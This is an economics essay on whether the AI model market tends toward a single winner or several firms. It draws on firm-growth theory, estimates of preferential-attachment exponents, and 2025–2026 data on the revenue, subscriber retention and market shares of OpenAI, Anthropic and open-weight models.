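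The result depends on how strict buyers are. When Lamberson set all the buyers in his model to accept a wide range of products, the top three products averaged 70%, 16% and 10% of sales. When all of them were very strict, most considered only about one product each, and sales were spread much more evenly. He notes that there is little data on how many options real buyers consider, so the model shows what could happen rather than what usually does.

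His small products also have no fixed costs and can survive on a handful of sales. A frontier AI model can't, but a small specialised one might. Korinek and Vipra counted more than a hundred notable models released since early 2023, including some designed to run on laptops or phones. A hospital that refuses to send patients' records to an outside company can't use a model that runs only in a developer's data centre, however popular it is. But as a general-purpose model gains abilities, fewer buyers have a reason to exclude it.

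### What could leave a single winner

In Sutton's theory, oligopoly depends on smaller firms being able to match the leader's research spending. Suppose instead that every firm spends the same fraction of its revenue on research. A firm twice as large then spends twice as much and, at r = 1.3, has about 2.5 times the pull. γ is therefore 1.3 even though customers don't care about size, and one firm eventually dominates. This would happen slowly, since the market would have to grow by a factor of tens of thousands before a leader with 51% reached 70%. It would be faster if r were higher or existing customers often chose again.

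Investors can break this connection between size and research by paying for research that a developer's revenue doesn't yet cover. Anthropic, for example, has made commitments that go far beyond its current revenue. If investors would fund only the leader, the connection would return, and the market could move from several firms towards one.

Fierce price competition could have the same effect. Duvall and Ford describe two firms that sell identical products and keep undercutting each other until the price covers only the cost of serving customers. Neither can then recover its entry cost. If firms foresee this, only one enters, and it charges a monopoly price. Intense competition can therefore cause high concentration, even though people usually take such competition as a sign of a healthy market.

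The AI market in 2024 resembled the start of such a price war, with prices close to running costs. In blind comparisons by users, OpenAI's leading model had about a 52% chance of beating Google's and a 57% chance of beating the fifth-ranked developer's. Korinek and Vipra compared the situation with the early days of digital platforms, when many companies lost money for years until only one or a few remained. A developer can avoid that outcome if its models are better at particular tasks or hard for customers to replace.

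Fewer firms would also survive if a firm's pull responded more strongly to research. At r = 2, where doubling research quadruples a firm's pull, two equal firms would spend everything they earned on research and so could not cover even a small entry cost. The leader could gain a further advantage if its own AI made its research more productive than its rivals', which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop.

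### What could make room for many sellers

The market could fragment if developers no longer gained many customers by building better models. If most people found a cheap model good enough for their work, r would fall. In the $100 billion example, a fall from 1.3 to 0.9 raises the number of firms from 3 to 15. Developers would still compete on the hardest tasks, but those tasks might be only a small part of the market.

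Knowledge spillovers also weaken the escalation, because a developer gains fewer customers from its research if that research improves rivals' products too. Open-weight models weaken the escalation further, since a newcomer can adapt one for far less than it would cost to train a model from scratch.

Someone still has to pay for the original training. Meta could give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. It had also entered the market late, with a first model clearly below the frontier, and free release offered a way to become relevant. A developer that depends on selling access to its models has less reason to give them away. Open-weight models are therefore more likely to lead to many sellers of AI services than to many frontier developers.

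New frontier developers can still enter the market if they have enough money. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three developers' models. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. xAI's entry also fits Sutton's theory, in which a market can replace its firms or add another without being able to support dozens.

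## Whether firms and products grow faster than in proportion to their size

In Sutton's theory, a market can lose one large firm and gain another because size alone doesn't determine who wins. People who expect a single winner disagree, and their argument requires growth in real markets to be faster than proportional to size (γ above 1). The cases for innovation and for a few large survivors can both hold when γ is 1 or below. In records of many thousands of firms, γ is about 1 or somewhat lower for most firms. These records combine many markets, so γ could still be higher in particular ones.

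### From growth rates to γ

If a firm's gains are proportional to size^γ, its percentage growth is proportional to size^(γ−1), because percentage growth is gains divided by size. Larger firms therefore grow by a higher percentage only when γ is above 1. Firms also lose customers, but if every firm loses the same percentage, all growth rates fall by the same number of percentage points and their order doesn't change. We can therefore tell from growth records whether γ is above or below 1 more reliably than we can estimate its exact value.

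A common test plots the logarithm of each firm's size at the end of a period against the logarithm of its size at the start. If Gibrat's law holds, the slope is 1. But γ can be well above or below 1 even when the slope is very close to 1. For example, if γ is 1.2 and one firm grows by 5%, a firm ten times as large grows by 7.9%, which gives a slope of only 1.012.

Estimates of γ can be too high because firms differ in quality. A firm with a better product is likely to be larger and to keep growing faster, even if customers don't care about its size. Estimates can also be too low because many small firms are young, and young firms tend to grow fast.

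Measured growth also depends on how a study treats firms that close. Suppose that 80 of 100 small firms grow by 10%, and the other 20 close when they would otherwise have shrunk by 40%. If all 100 had survived, their average growth would have been zero. A researcher who counts only the survivors measures 10%, while one who counts each closure as a loss of 100% measures −12%. Large firms can shrink by 40% without closing, so a study of survivors alone overstates how fast small firms grow compared with large ones.

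### Tests of Gibrat's law

*Tests of Alternative Theories of Firm Growth* (Evans, 1987) compares the employment growth of US manufacturers between 1976 and 1982 with their size and age. Larger and older firms grew more slowly, even after allowing for closures. In *Gibrat's Law*, a survey of about 60 such tests, Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik put Evans's sample at about 20,000 firms and note that very small ones were under-represented.

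Evans also studied individual industries in *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age* (1987), which covers 42,339 firms in 100 randomly chosen manufacturing industries. About a third of the young firms and 15% of the older ones disappeared within four years. After correcting for this, he again found that growth rates fell with size, and they did so in 89% of the industries. γ was clearly below 1 for small firms and closer to 1 for large ones.

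Hall (1987), in *The Relationship between Firm Size and Firm Growth*, studied publicly traded US manufacturers, which are much larger than most firms. She found a weak departure from Gibrat's law among the smaller companies in her sample and none among the larger ones, even after allowing for companies that dropped out of the sample. A company's growth in one year was largely unrelated to its growth in other years. If being ahead made it steadily easier to pull further ahead, the same companies should have kept growing unusually fast.

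The results also depend on whether a study counts firms that closed. Acs and Audretsch included them when they compared average growth across four size classes in 408 US manufacturing industries, and found no significant difference in 60% of the industries. Fariñas and Moreno also found no significant difference overall among 1,971 Spanish manufacturers. Small firms that survived grew faster, but small firms also failed more often, and the two effects cancelled out. This fits the argument that fixed costs harm small firms most, because those costs may cause small firms to close instead of growing slowly.

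Santarelli and colleagues conclude that Gibrat's law holds in some cases but not in general. It fits best among the largest firms and in some service industries. It usually fails because small surviving firms grow faster than larger ones, which is the opposite of what super-linear attachment predicts.

The result also depends on whether size is measured by workplace or by firm. Acs and Armington studied records of about 6 million American workplaces from 1994 and 1995. Employment grew more slowly at larger workplaces, but its growth was not significantly related to the size of the firm that owned them. A full shop can't grow much, but the chain that owns it can open another. Competition between chains depends on the size of the whole firm, and for whole firms the result is close to γ = 1.

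### How public companies grow

These tests mostly show whether γ is above or below 1. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, Kempes and colleagues, 2021) makes it possible to calculate its value. The paper uses the accounts of 31,553 companies on US stock markets between 1950 and 2018 and measures size by assets, the value of everything a company owns. In its model, a company's assets grow by its net income (profit after all expenses) plus whatever it borrows.

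Net income rose in proportion to assets^0.85. Debts averaged about half of assets regardless of a company's size, so each dollar of profit came with about two dollars of new assets. Growth in dollars is therefore also proportional to assets^0.85, which makes γ about 0.85. A company with 100 times the assets of another grows at half the percentage rate, for example 5% a year instead of 10%.

Borrowing can raise γ. Among 3,160 Chinese companies, income rose as assets^0.83, much as in the US, but debts rose as assets^1.09, so larger companies had more debt for each dollar of assets. In Zhang and colleagues' growth equation, γ would be about 0.92 if borrowing paid for 50 cents of each extra dollar of assets, and above 1 if it paid for more than about 65 cents. Zhang and colleagues found that returns fell with size in both countries, but a leader that can borrow more easily than its rivals could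 turn a mild disadvantage of size into an advantage.

Hall found a value closer to 1 for large companies, but she measured employment, not assets, and covered only manufacturing. In the theory behind the 0.85, a company's age follows from its size, so the theory can't separate the effects of size and age. Zhang and colleagues also concentrated on profitable companies, so their estimate is weak evidence about companies that spend investors' money to grow for years before making a profit, as companies competing for a new market often do at first. Their curve also fits exceptional companies poorly. Apple, for example, grew much faster than the curve.

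### What the distribution of firm sizes shows

Researchers have also tried to infer how firms grow from the sizes they reach. In *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes*, Axtell (2001) used data on every tax-paying firm in the United States, whereas earlier work had relied on samples with few small firms. He found that the chance that a firm is larger than a size s is inversely proportional to s, a pattern called Zipf's law. For every firm with more than 10,000 employees, there are about ten with more than 1,000 and a hundred with more than 100. Axtell notes in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf-Distributed* that the Census counted about 5.5 million firms, of which just over 16,000 had more than 500 employees.

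Simon's model can produce this pattern with γ = 1. *Continuum rich-get-richer processes* (Dewhurst, Danforth and Dodds, 2018) describes a version in which each newcomer either founds a firm or joins an existing one with a chance proportional to its number of employees. If one newcomer in 18 founds a firm, the chance that a firm has more than s employees falls as 1/s^1.06, almost exactly as in the 1997 data.

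The match is weaker evidence for γ = 1 than it looks, because a market with γ slightly above 1 can show a power law for a very long time. A model can also produce realistic firm sizes from unrealistic growth. In *Firm Sizes*, Axtell examined a standard random-growth model that leads to a power law and found that its firms fluctuate in size quite differently from real ones. His data also cover the whole economy, so they include firms that don't compete with each other for customers, such as a bank and a bakery.

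### Exponents for songs, films and citations

Networks allow a more direct measurement, because researchers can often see when each link formed. Jeong, Néda and Barabási, in *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*, took a network's members at a given date and tracked which of them gained links over a short period afterwards, usually a year. They then calculated how the rate of gain depended on the number of links a member already had. The period needs to be short because each link becomes a smaller part of the total as the network grows, so gains from different years aren't directly comparable.

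*Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (Kunegis, Blattner and Moser, 2013) studied 47 networks. It ordered each network's links by time and used the first 75% to predict which members would gain the last 25%. The exponent was above 1, meaning faster-than-proportional growth, in 30% of the networks and below 1 in the other 70%.

| Network | Who or what gains links | Estimated γ |
|---|---|---|
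| Citations | Physics papers published in 1988 | 0.95 |
| Internet | Networks that make up the internet | 1.05 |
| Films | Actors, through shared films | 0.81 |
| Neuroscience | Scientists, through shared papers | 0.79 |
| Netflix and Amazon ratings | Films and products | Below 1 |
| Wikipedia edits | Articles | Above 1 |
| Last.fm | Songs and bands, through plays | 1.3 to 1.5 |

The first four estimates come from Jeong and colleagues, who gave a margin of about 0.1 for all but the internet figure. That figure rests on a single year, and they treated it as consistent with 1. The exponent for actors was between 0.7 and 1 when a new actor joined the network, but close to 1 when two established actors worked together for the first time. A firm's γ could similarly differ between people new to a market and customers adding a second service.

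The Last.fm figures look like the best evidence for super-linear growth, but part of the effect may come from repeat use. Last.fm counts every play, so one devoted fan can add hundreds to a song's total. Most rating sites let each person rate a film only once, so a film that most users have already rated can gain few more ratings. Repeat use can't be the whole explanation, because the message networks also count repeats and had exponents below 1. Similarly, a firm's revenue growth can be super-linear because existing customers buy more, even if its growth in new customers isn't.

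The fitting method Kunegis and colleagues used can also distort the exponent. Suppose growth is exactly proportional, so each song gains on average one new play for every three old ones. Songs with one old play then gain a third of a play on average, and songs with 100 gain 33. The fit averages the logarithms of new plays, counting zero plays as 0.1. Most songs with one old play gain none, which pulls their average far down. If plays arrive independently, comparing the two groups gives an exponent of about 1.3, although the true value is 1.

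Songs that first appear in the last quarter of the data have the opposite effect. They start from zero and are included only if they gain at least one play, which makes small songs seem to grow faster. The measured exponent therefore depends partly on how many new songs arrive. But Kunegis and colleagues found that the largest members tended to be relatively bigger in networks with exponents of 1.3 to 1.5 than in those with exponents well below 1. This supports the view that the two kinds of network really differ, though it doesn't establish exactly where γ = 1 falls.

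### Why concentration has risen

Large firms' share of the economy has grown a lot, even if γ is usually no higher than 1. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann tracked the largest 1% of US corporations for about a century and found that their share of assets, sales and profits rose persistently, according to Yao (2023), in *A Tale of Sunset Industries*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, examined nine of its members between 2002 and 2014. The average share of an industry's eight largest business groups rose from 39% to 44%, according to *Monopoly Myths* by ITIF, a think tank that argues that large firms have mostly earned their success.

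Luck alone can raise concentration. If 100 firms start at the same size and their growth rates vary at random each year around the same average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the market's HHI will rise from 100 to about 160 after 50 years.

Autor and co-authors suggest that global competition and easier price comparison may also have made customers more sensitive to differences between firms, and so better at finding the best one. They used US Census records going back to 1982 for six broad sectors, including manufacturing, retail and services, and found that sales had moved towards the most productive firms in each industry, which economists call superstar firms. The industries where concentration rose most also had faster productivity growth and more innovation, which ITIF takes as evidence that the leaders were winning by being better.

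Such a change raises concentration even when γ = 0. Suppose one of two firms has a product that is 10% better. If a 1% better product attracts customers 4% faster, the better firm gets 59% of the market. If buyers become more sensitive and a 1% better product attracts them 10% faster, the firm's share rises to 72%. The HHI rises from about 5,200 to about 6,000 and then stops rising, because neither firm gains anything from its size.

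Olmstead-Rumsey (2020), in *Market Concentration and the Productivity Slowdown*, attributes rising concentration and slower productivity growth to a lack of large innovations. Among US public companies, the average productivity gap between a firm and the largest firm in its industry widened considerably between 1990 and 2010. In her model, two firms in each industry compete on price and research, and an innovation may bring a small or large improvement. When large improvements become rarer, a firm that has fallen behind has less chance of leaping ahead, so it puts less effort into research. Gaps widen, leaders' average market share rises and productivity grows more slowly, as happened in the US after 2000.

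In this model, both firms usually innovate most when they are level, and each innovates less as the gap grows, so the leader doesn't keep pulling further ahead. A leader's share can therefore be higher on average without each gain making the next one easier. Yao reaches a similar result from the fact that ideas are getting harder to find. Firms that are behind depend on research and imitation to catch up, so harder research slows them more than it slows the leaders. In his data on US sectors since 1987, sectors with lower research productivity were more concentrated.

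The most recent version of this work, *Are Markups Too High?* (Cavenaile, Celik and Tian, 2026), describes a market closer to one with a few large survivors than to one with a single winner. It uses a model in which several superstar firms compete with one another and with many small firms, fitted to US data from 1976 to 2016. It found that most of the rise in markups, the gap between prices and costs, came from weaker competition by small firms rather than among the large ones.

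Cavenaile and colleagues also found that a firm's innovation first rises and then falls as its sales grow relative to its industry's. If innovation is what attracts customers, growth could help a medium-sized firm catch up without helping a dominant one pull further away. γ might then be above 1 for medium-sized firms and below 1 for dominant ones, much as it would be if the benefits of users' data levelled off.

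### National chains and local markets

Concentration can even rise nationally while customers get more choice. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one shop. Each shop has 10% of national sales, so the national HHI is 1,000, but the HHI in every town is 10,000. A chain then opens a branch in each town and takes half of the sales there. It now has 50% of the national market and each original shop has 5%, so the national HHI rises to 2,750. But the HHI in every town falls to 5,000, and customers have two shops instead of one.

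Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg found that services, retail and wholesale trade accounted for all of the rise in national concentration between 1977 and 2013, while concentration in manufacturing fell. The leading firms grew by entering more local markets, helped by software that costs a lot to develop but makes every branch cheaper to run. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found that average local concentration fell as national concentration rose.

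Local concentration is the better guide to competition between restaurants or supermarkets, but national or global concentration matters more for an online service that anyone in the country can use, because it may have no separate local market. Industry statistics can still mislead, because an industry as officially defined often includes companies that don't compete with each other, and many of the figures leave out imports. ITIF adds that most industries remain well below the level of concentration that normally worries competition authorities.

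### How averages can hide a market that tips

Pooling firms from different markets can make γ look too low. The table shows two markets, both with γ = 1.2. The mature market adds 2% to its customers in a year, and the new one adds 50%. In each, the leader starts with 90% of the customers and wins about 93% of those added.

| Firm | Customers at the start | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Leader in the mature market | 900,000 | 2.1% |
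| Rival in the mature market | 100,000 | 1.3% |
| Leader in the new market | 9,000 | 51.8% |
| Rival in the new market | 1,000 | 33.4% |

The leader grows faster than its rival in both markets. But the two largest of the four firms grow slowest, so someone who put all four in one sample would conclude that γ was far below 1. Evans's comparisons within industries reduce this problem, although an industry can still contain many separate markets.

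Firms that have already won their markets add to the distortion. A company with 95% of a market can hardly grow faster than the market itself, however much its size helps it. Samples of large public companies include such firms long after they won, when their growth no longer reflects how they won.

Average concentration figures have the same weakness. The OECD's rise from 39% to 44% could mean that the leading groups gained about five points in every industry, or that they went from 39% to 99% in one of twelve industries and gained nothing in the rest.

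Market shares within individual industries are more informative, but they don't determine the value of γ either. In *Simple model of market share dynamics based on clients' firm-switching decisions*, Hickey (2023) simulated 2,500 customers who occasionally reconsider which firm to use. With γ = 0.95, many small firms shared the market, and with γ = 1.05, one firm had most or nearly all of it. The simulations were long enough for this small difference in γ to have a large effect. If each customer reconsidered once a year, the simulations would represent 4,000 years.

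Hickey compared his model with Sutton's records of 45 Japanese markets over 23 years. In those markets, when one firm had four times another's share, its share fluctuated slightly less than half as much from year to year, relative to its size. The model reproduced this pattern well. But roughly the same pattern arises whenever many customers switch independently, so it is barely possible to tell γ = 0.95 from γ = 1.05 using these fluctuations.

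The spread of a new technology raises a similar difficulty. Dosi, Moneta and Stepanova (2019), in *Dynamic increasing returns and innovation diffusion*, fitted urn models to the adoption of motor ships in several European countries. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again when few potential users remain. Dosi and colleagues showed that an urn with positive feedback can reproduce this curve if its rule changes over time. They were interested in the path a market takes over a limited period, not where it ends up.

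However, an S-curve can also arise when γ = 1, if shipowners occasionally reconsider their choice and motor ships attract them slightly more than older ships with the same share would. The better technology then takes over because of its quality. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare sellers of similar quality but different sizes in the same market, and count the new customers each one wins while the market is still growing.

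## Whether AI customers and revenue are gathering around one developer

The AI market is young and growing fast, so it is a good place to look for an advantage of size. So far, neither customers nor revenue is gathering around one developer. OpenAI's ChatGPT still has the most users, but its share fell during 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was about a third of OpenAI's, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was far larger.

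### Who pays for AI, and for how long

The most detailed evidence on consumers comes from card payments. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 174 million US consumers and 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026 to track payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of the four, nearly all for basic plans that cost $30 a month or less. OpenAI's paying customers made up 2.4% of consumers, or more than four in five of those who paid any of the four, and Anthropic's made up 0.5%.

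Other banks' data give similar figures. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) puts the share of households that pay at 3%. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites an estimate of about 2% from PNC Bank, whose customers kept a subscription for seven months on average.

The card data leave out free users and business accounts, and may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Egan and colleagues kept only months with at least 20 transactions, to be fairly sure of seeing each person's main card, which left 82 million consumers. One of the four researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data, though he states that it did not direct the work.

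Few customers stayed long. Depending on the developer, only 20% to 45% were still paying after a year. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, gives more of the paper's figures for first-time subscribers:

| Service | Still paying after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 55% | about 45% |
| Anthropic | about 65% | about 40% | about 30% |
| Netflix and Spotify | – | – | about 70% |

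Google kept the smallest share of the four developers. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that the median for business software is 91% of revenue kept each year, though companies buying software are not directly comparable with people paying for a chatbot.

Most cancellations come early. OpenAI lost 23% of its new subscribers in the first month, but only 10 more percentage points between the sixth month and the twelfth, so someone who had stayed for six months had about an 82% chance of staying for another six. The low annual retention figures partly reflect people who try a service briefly, and OpenAI has a core of customers who are much harder to win away.

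Customers switched more often around major model releases. Many also paid for several services at once (multihoming), but this became less common as each developer's models gained capabilities, which makes a single winner more plausible.

### What happens to the urn models when customers leave

In the urn models, customers never leave, so a leader's share can change only as fast as the market grows. With retention this low, more than half of a developer's customers must choose again or be replaced by new ones every year. Each of those choices affects market shares in the same way as a new customer's choice.

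Suppose a market has stopped growing, two otherwise equal rivals keep the same percentage of their customers, and each customer who leaves is replaced by one who chooses by the size^γ rule. The table shows how long a leader with 51% of the market would typically take to reach 70%.

| γ | 20% stay each year | 45% stay | 91% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 years | 19 years | 163 years |
| 1.5 | 4 years | 8 years | 66 years |
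| 2 | 2 years | 4 years | 34 years |

In the original urn with γ = 1.2, the market would have to grow 4.7 million-fold to produce the same change, which no real market could do. With 45% retention, turnover alone produces that change in about two decades. Low retention also makes a leader lose share faster when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.5, a leader with 60% would fall to about 55% in less than two years.

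Low retention makes market shares respond sooner to what customers currently prefer, whether that is a larger developer or a better product. It therefore doesn't prevent a single winner by itself.

OpenAI also kept its customers better than its smaller rival Anthropic. If both won the same number of new subscribers and each lost customers at its own steady rate, OpenAI would end up with about 60% of the two firms' customers. Its size may have helped, for example through habit, and its product may also have suited beginners, but the card data are not enough to tell these effects apart.

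### How easily customers substitute one service for another

Someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may simply like AI, or may find that each service makes the other more useful. Egan and colleagues separated these explanations using a model of demand and data that follow the same people over time. They found that consumers differ greatly in how much they value AI in general, but have much weaker preferences for one developer over another. Consumers also increasingly treat the services as substitutes, so a second subscription adds less for someone who already has one.

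These customers are very sensitive to price. Faisal reports the paper's estimate that a 10% price rise would cut demand by 46%. Egan and colleagues conclude that developers will have little power to raise prices and that consumers will keep a large share of the benefits.

They make an exception for a developer whose models reach a quality that rivals cannot match. Customers care about quality, so such a lead could give that developer lasting market power. But the leading developers' models had become more alike by April 2026. The data end that month, before the GPT-6 and Claude 5 generations.

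Weak loyalty also raises γ if growth lets a developer lower its prices or improve its product, because customers respond more strongly to those changes. If the 46% applies when one developer alone raises its price, a 1% lower price attracts roughly 4.6% more demand. γ would then exceed 1 if doubling a developer's customers let it cut prices by about 14%, or make an equally valuable improvement to its product. A single developer could therefore still win the market later, despite strong competition today, if growth brings an advantage that large.

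Recent market shares suggest that AI customers and revenue aren't gathering around one developer. The University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge* describes *Who Pays for AI?*, a study of British bank and card payments. It reports that between December 2025 and July 2026, ChatGPT's share of spending on AI subscriptions fell from 74% to 53%, while Claude's rose from 7% to 29%. The two services' contribution to the HHI, a measure of market concentration, fell from about 5,500 to 3,650. Part of Claude's gain came from customers choosing more expensive plans, so its share of subscribers probably rose less than its share of spending.

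ChatGPT has lost share among free users too. It had 46.4% of AI users worldwide in May 2026, down from a majority earlier in the year, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Has a Loyalty Problem and Gemini Knows It* (2026).

In a growing market, a leader can keep all its users and still lose share if most newcomers go elsewhere. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study described by the University of Maryland, used app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth for the whole category, and there was little sign that one leading assistant directly took users from another. Egan and colleagues found more switching around releases, but they studied paying customers, and paying for a second service costs more than downloading a free one.

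### Whether the largest seller has grown fastest

Revenue includes spending by businesses as well as consumers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to the company's securities filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI does not publish accounts, but Bloomberg reported that its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese news article, *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (凤凰网, 2026). That was up from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and 2.6 times the figure a year earlier, which implies about $3.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

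If a firm's gain in revenue is proportional to size^γ, two firms' sizes and gains are enough to calculate γ.

| Period | Larger seller at the start | Smaller seller at the start | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 to Q2 2026 | OpenAI, $3.8bn to $6.7bn (about +75%) | Anthropic, $1.4bn to $11.6bn (about +730%) | −1.3 |
| Q2 to Q3 2026 | Anthropic, $11.6bn to $17bn (+47%) | OpenAI, $6.7bn to $10bn (+49%) | 0.9 |

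The larger seller grew more slowly in both periods, so neither period suggests super-linear growth. But the two values of γ are too far apart for both to measure the effect of size. If a negative γ did measure it, being large would drive customers away. It is far more likely that Anthropic's product had something business customers wanted, and that this mattered more than OpenAI's larger size.

The second value is closer to what the theory would predict, but small corrections move it from below 1 to above 1. Because the revenue figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters. Adding that amount back would raise γ to about 1.1. OpenAI also cut its prices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so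 correcting only Anthropic's revenue probably adds too much. Price cuts also bring in customers, some of whom would not have bought at the old price.

Revenue can also understate demand for the leader's product. The University of Maryland (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had been limiting customers' use at peak hours. A company short of computing power can grow only as fast as it adds more, however many people want to buy. By contrast, some of OpenAI's growth depended on investors' willingness to cover losses, since its adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter was larger than its revenue.

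The two companies also count sales differently. Anthropic includes everything that customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own portion in some of those arrangements. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method records $100 and the second $80. This affects the gap between their reported sales more than their growth rates, as long as each keeps selling through the same channels.

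The table omits Google because much of its AI revenue comes bundled with its office software and cloud services. Two firms and two growth periods would be too few to estimate γ even with perfect accounts. A convincing test would need data on many sellers over many quarters, including a measure of how good each seller's models were at the time.

### Two markets with different leaders

OpenAI and Anthropic lead different markets, and combining those markets hides this. According to the Chinese article, OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter, to about half of its total revenue. Egan and colleagues put consumers' share of Anthropic's revenue at about 20%. If that share still holds, the figures divide roughly as follows.

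| Market | Leader's growth, Q2 to Q3 2026 | Smaller seller's growth |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Anthropic, $9.3bn to $13.6bn (+47%) | OpenAI, $2.5bn to $5bn (+100%) |
| Consumers | OpenAI, $4.2bn to $5bn (about +20%) | Anthropic, $2.3bn to $3.4bn (+47%) |

In each market the smaller seller grew much faster in percentage terms, although growth looks almost proportional when revenues are combined. The calculated γ is about 0.4 for businesses and negative for consumers.

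Estimates of the business market depend on which sales they include. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on calling language models directly from their own software, nearly double OpenAI's share. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and its estimate leaves out Google's bundled sales. Pejic thinks the gap is widening, but OpenAI's business revenue has doubled, which suggests otherwise.

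OpenRouter gives a clearer view of how businesses choose models. It is a marketplace where software companies can use many developers' models through one account. When Anthropic and Google released new models in early 2025, customers adopted them quickly, and usage levelled off within weeks. Some releases mainly took usage from rival models, while others mainly increased total usage. Many applications used several models at once, which is easy for a software company when they are all available through the same account.

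On both OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, most usage goes to models well below the most capable. Role play and translation, for example, rely mainly on weaker models, presumably because the best ones are not worth their higher price for those tasks. A developer with the most capable model would not automatically win this business. However, OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) warn in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that its user base is limited and that its figures overrepresent models that are hard to buy elsewhere.

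Large companies may switch less easily, because they have to check a new model's security, set up administrative controls and train employees. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) surveyed business leaders to find out whether a few early leaders would come to dominate generative AI, as happened in some internet markets. Charles River Associates, the consultancy that published the work, describes the findings as both encouraging and cautionary, and says the economics of generative AI differ meaningfully from those of the internet markets.

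Egan and colleagues note that AI companies generally don't train their models on business customers' data, so Anthropic's business sales do little to feed the loop between users' data and better models. OpenAI had far more paying consumers, whose data developers can more often use, but it still lost share to Anthropic among consumers. The loop may exist, but during this period it was too weak to protect OpenAI's share, even though OpenAI should have gained the most from it.

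Investment has not gathered around one developer either. Pejic reports that Anthropic raised $107 billion through its stock-market debut and a private placement, and argues that this leaves OpenAI at a serious disadvantage. But The Straits Times reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. As long as investors fund more than one developer, a smaller one can match the leader's research.

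### Open-weight models

Nobody needs to buy an open-weight model, so revenue is a poor measure of how widely people use them. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. For most comparisons, they included only models less than a year old, because automatic software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses.

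Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of people began adapting it and sharing the results. Developers outside the top 20 went from about 20% of downloads to more than half. A market led by three companies would be very unlikely to become so much less concentrated within a few years if γ were well above 1 and the leaders' products were as good as everyone else's.

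Chinese developers have made the most recent gains. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, those from China had 17.1% of downloads and those from the United States had 15.8%. Most of the other downloads were of models from individuals and online communities not linked to a country. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6%, and Longpre and colleagues thought these two could lead a new period of concentration.

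Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a hobbyist may download ten models and never open them. A community that repackages other developers' models was the largest source of recent downloads, with 16.4% of the total. Counting those downloads towards the original developers would make concentration look higher.

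American companies use the Chinese models too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs reported that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They called the trend a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work.

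Grogan (2026) goes much further in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that freely available models have matched the best commercial ones, so training a large model no longer gives a company a lasting advantage. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million.

The revenue figures count against the strong version of this argument. Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold in a year when customers could download capable models for free, so many businesses evidently thought Anthropic's were worth paying for. The best open-weight models also remain some months behind. The evidence better fits a more modest version, in which free models limit what developers can charge for routine work and give customers an alternative if a leader raises its prices.

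### Chips and cloud computing

Some of the markets that supply AI developers are much more concentrated than others. Nvidia had an estimated 98% share of data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. In cloud computing, Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had about 30% of the market in mid-2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The table combines these figures with the shares above.

| Market | Largest share | HHI |
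|---|---|---|
| Data-centre graphics chips, early 2024 | 98% | at least 9,600 |
| UK spending on AI subscriptions, July 2026 | 53% | about 3,700 to 4,000 |
| Cloud computing, mid-2025 | about 30% | about 1,500 |
| Downloads of recent open-weight models, 2024–25 | 16% | about 500 |

The chip market comes closest to having a single winner, but the 98% figure leaves out processors that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic has committed to buying Amazon's Trainium chips, and Google trains its models on its own chips. Grogan expects Nvidia to face stronger competition in running models than in training them, because buyers of chips for running models care mainly about how much work they get per dollar.

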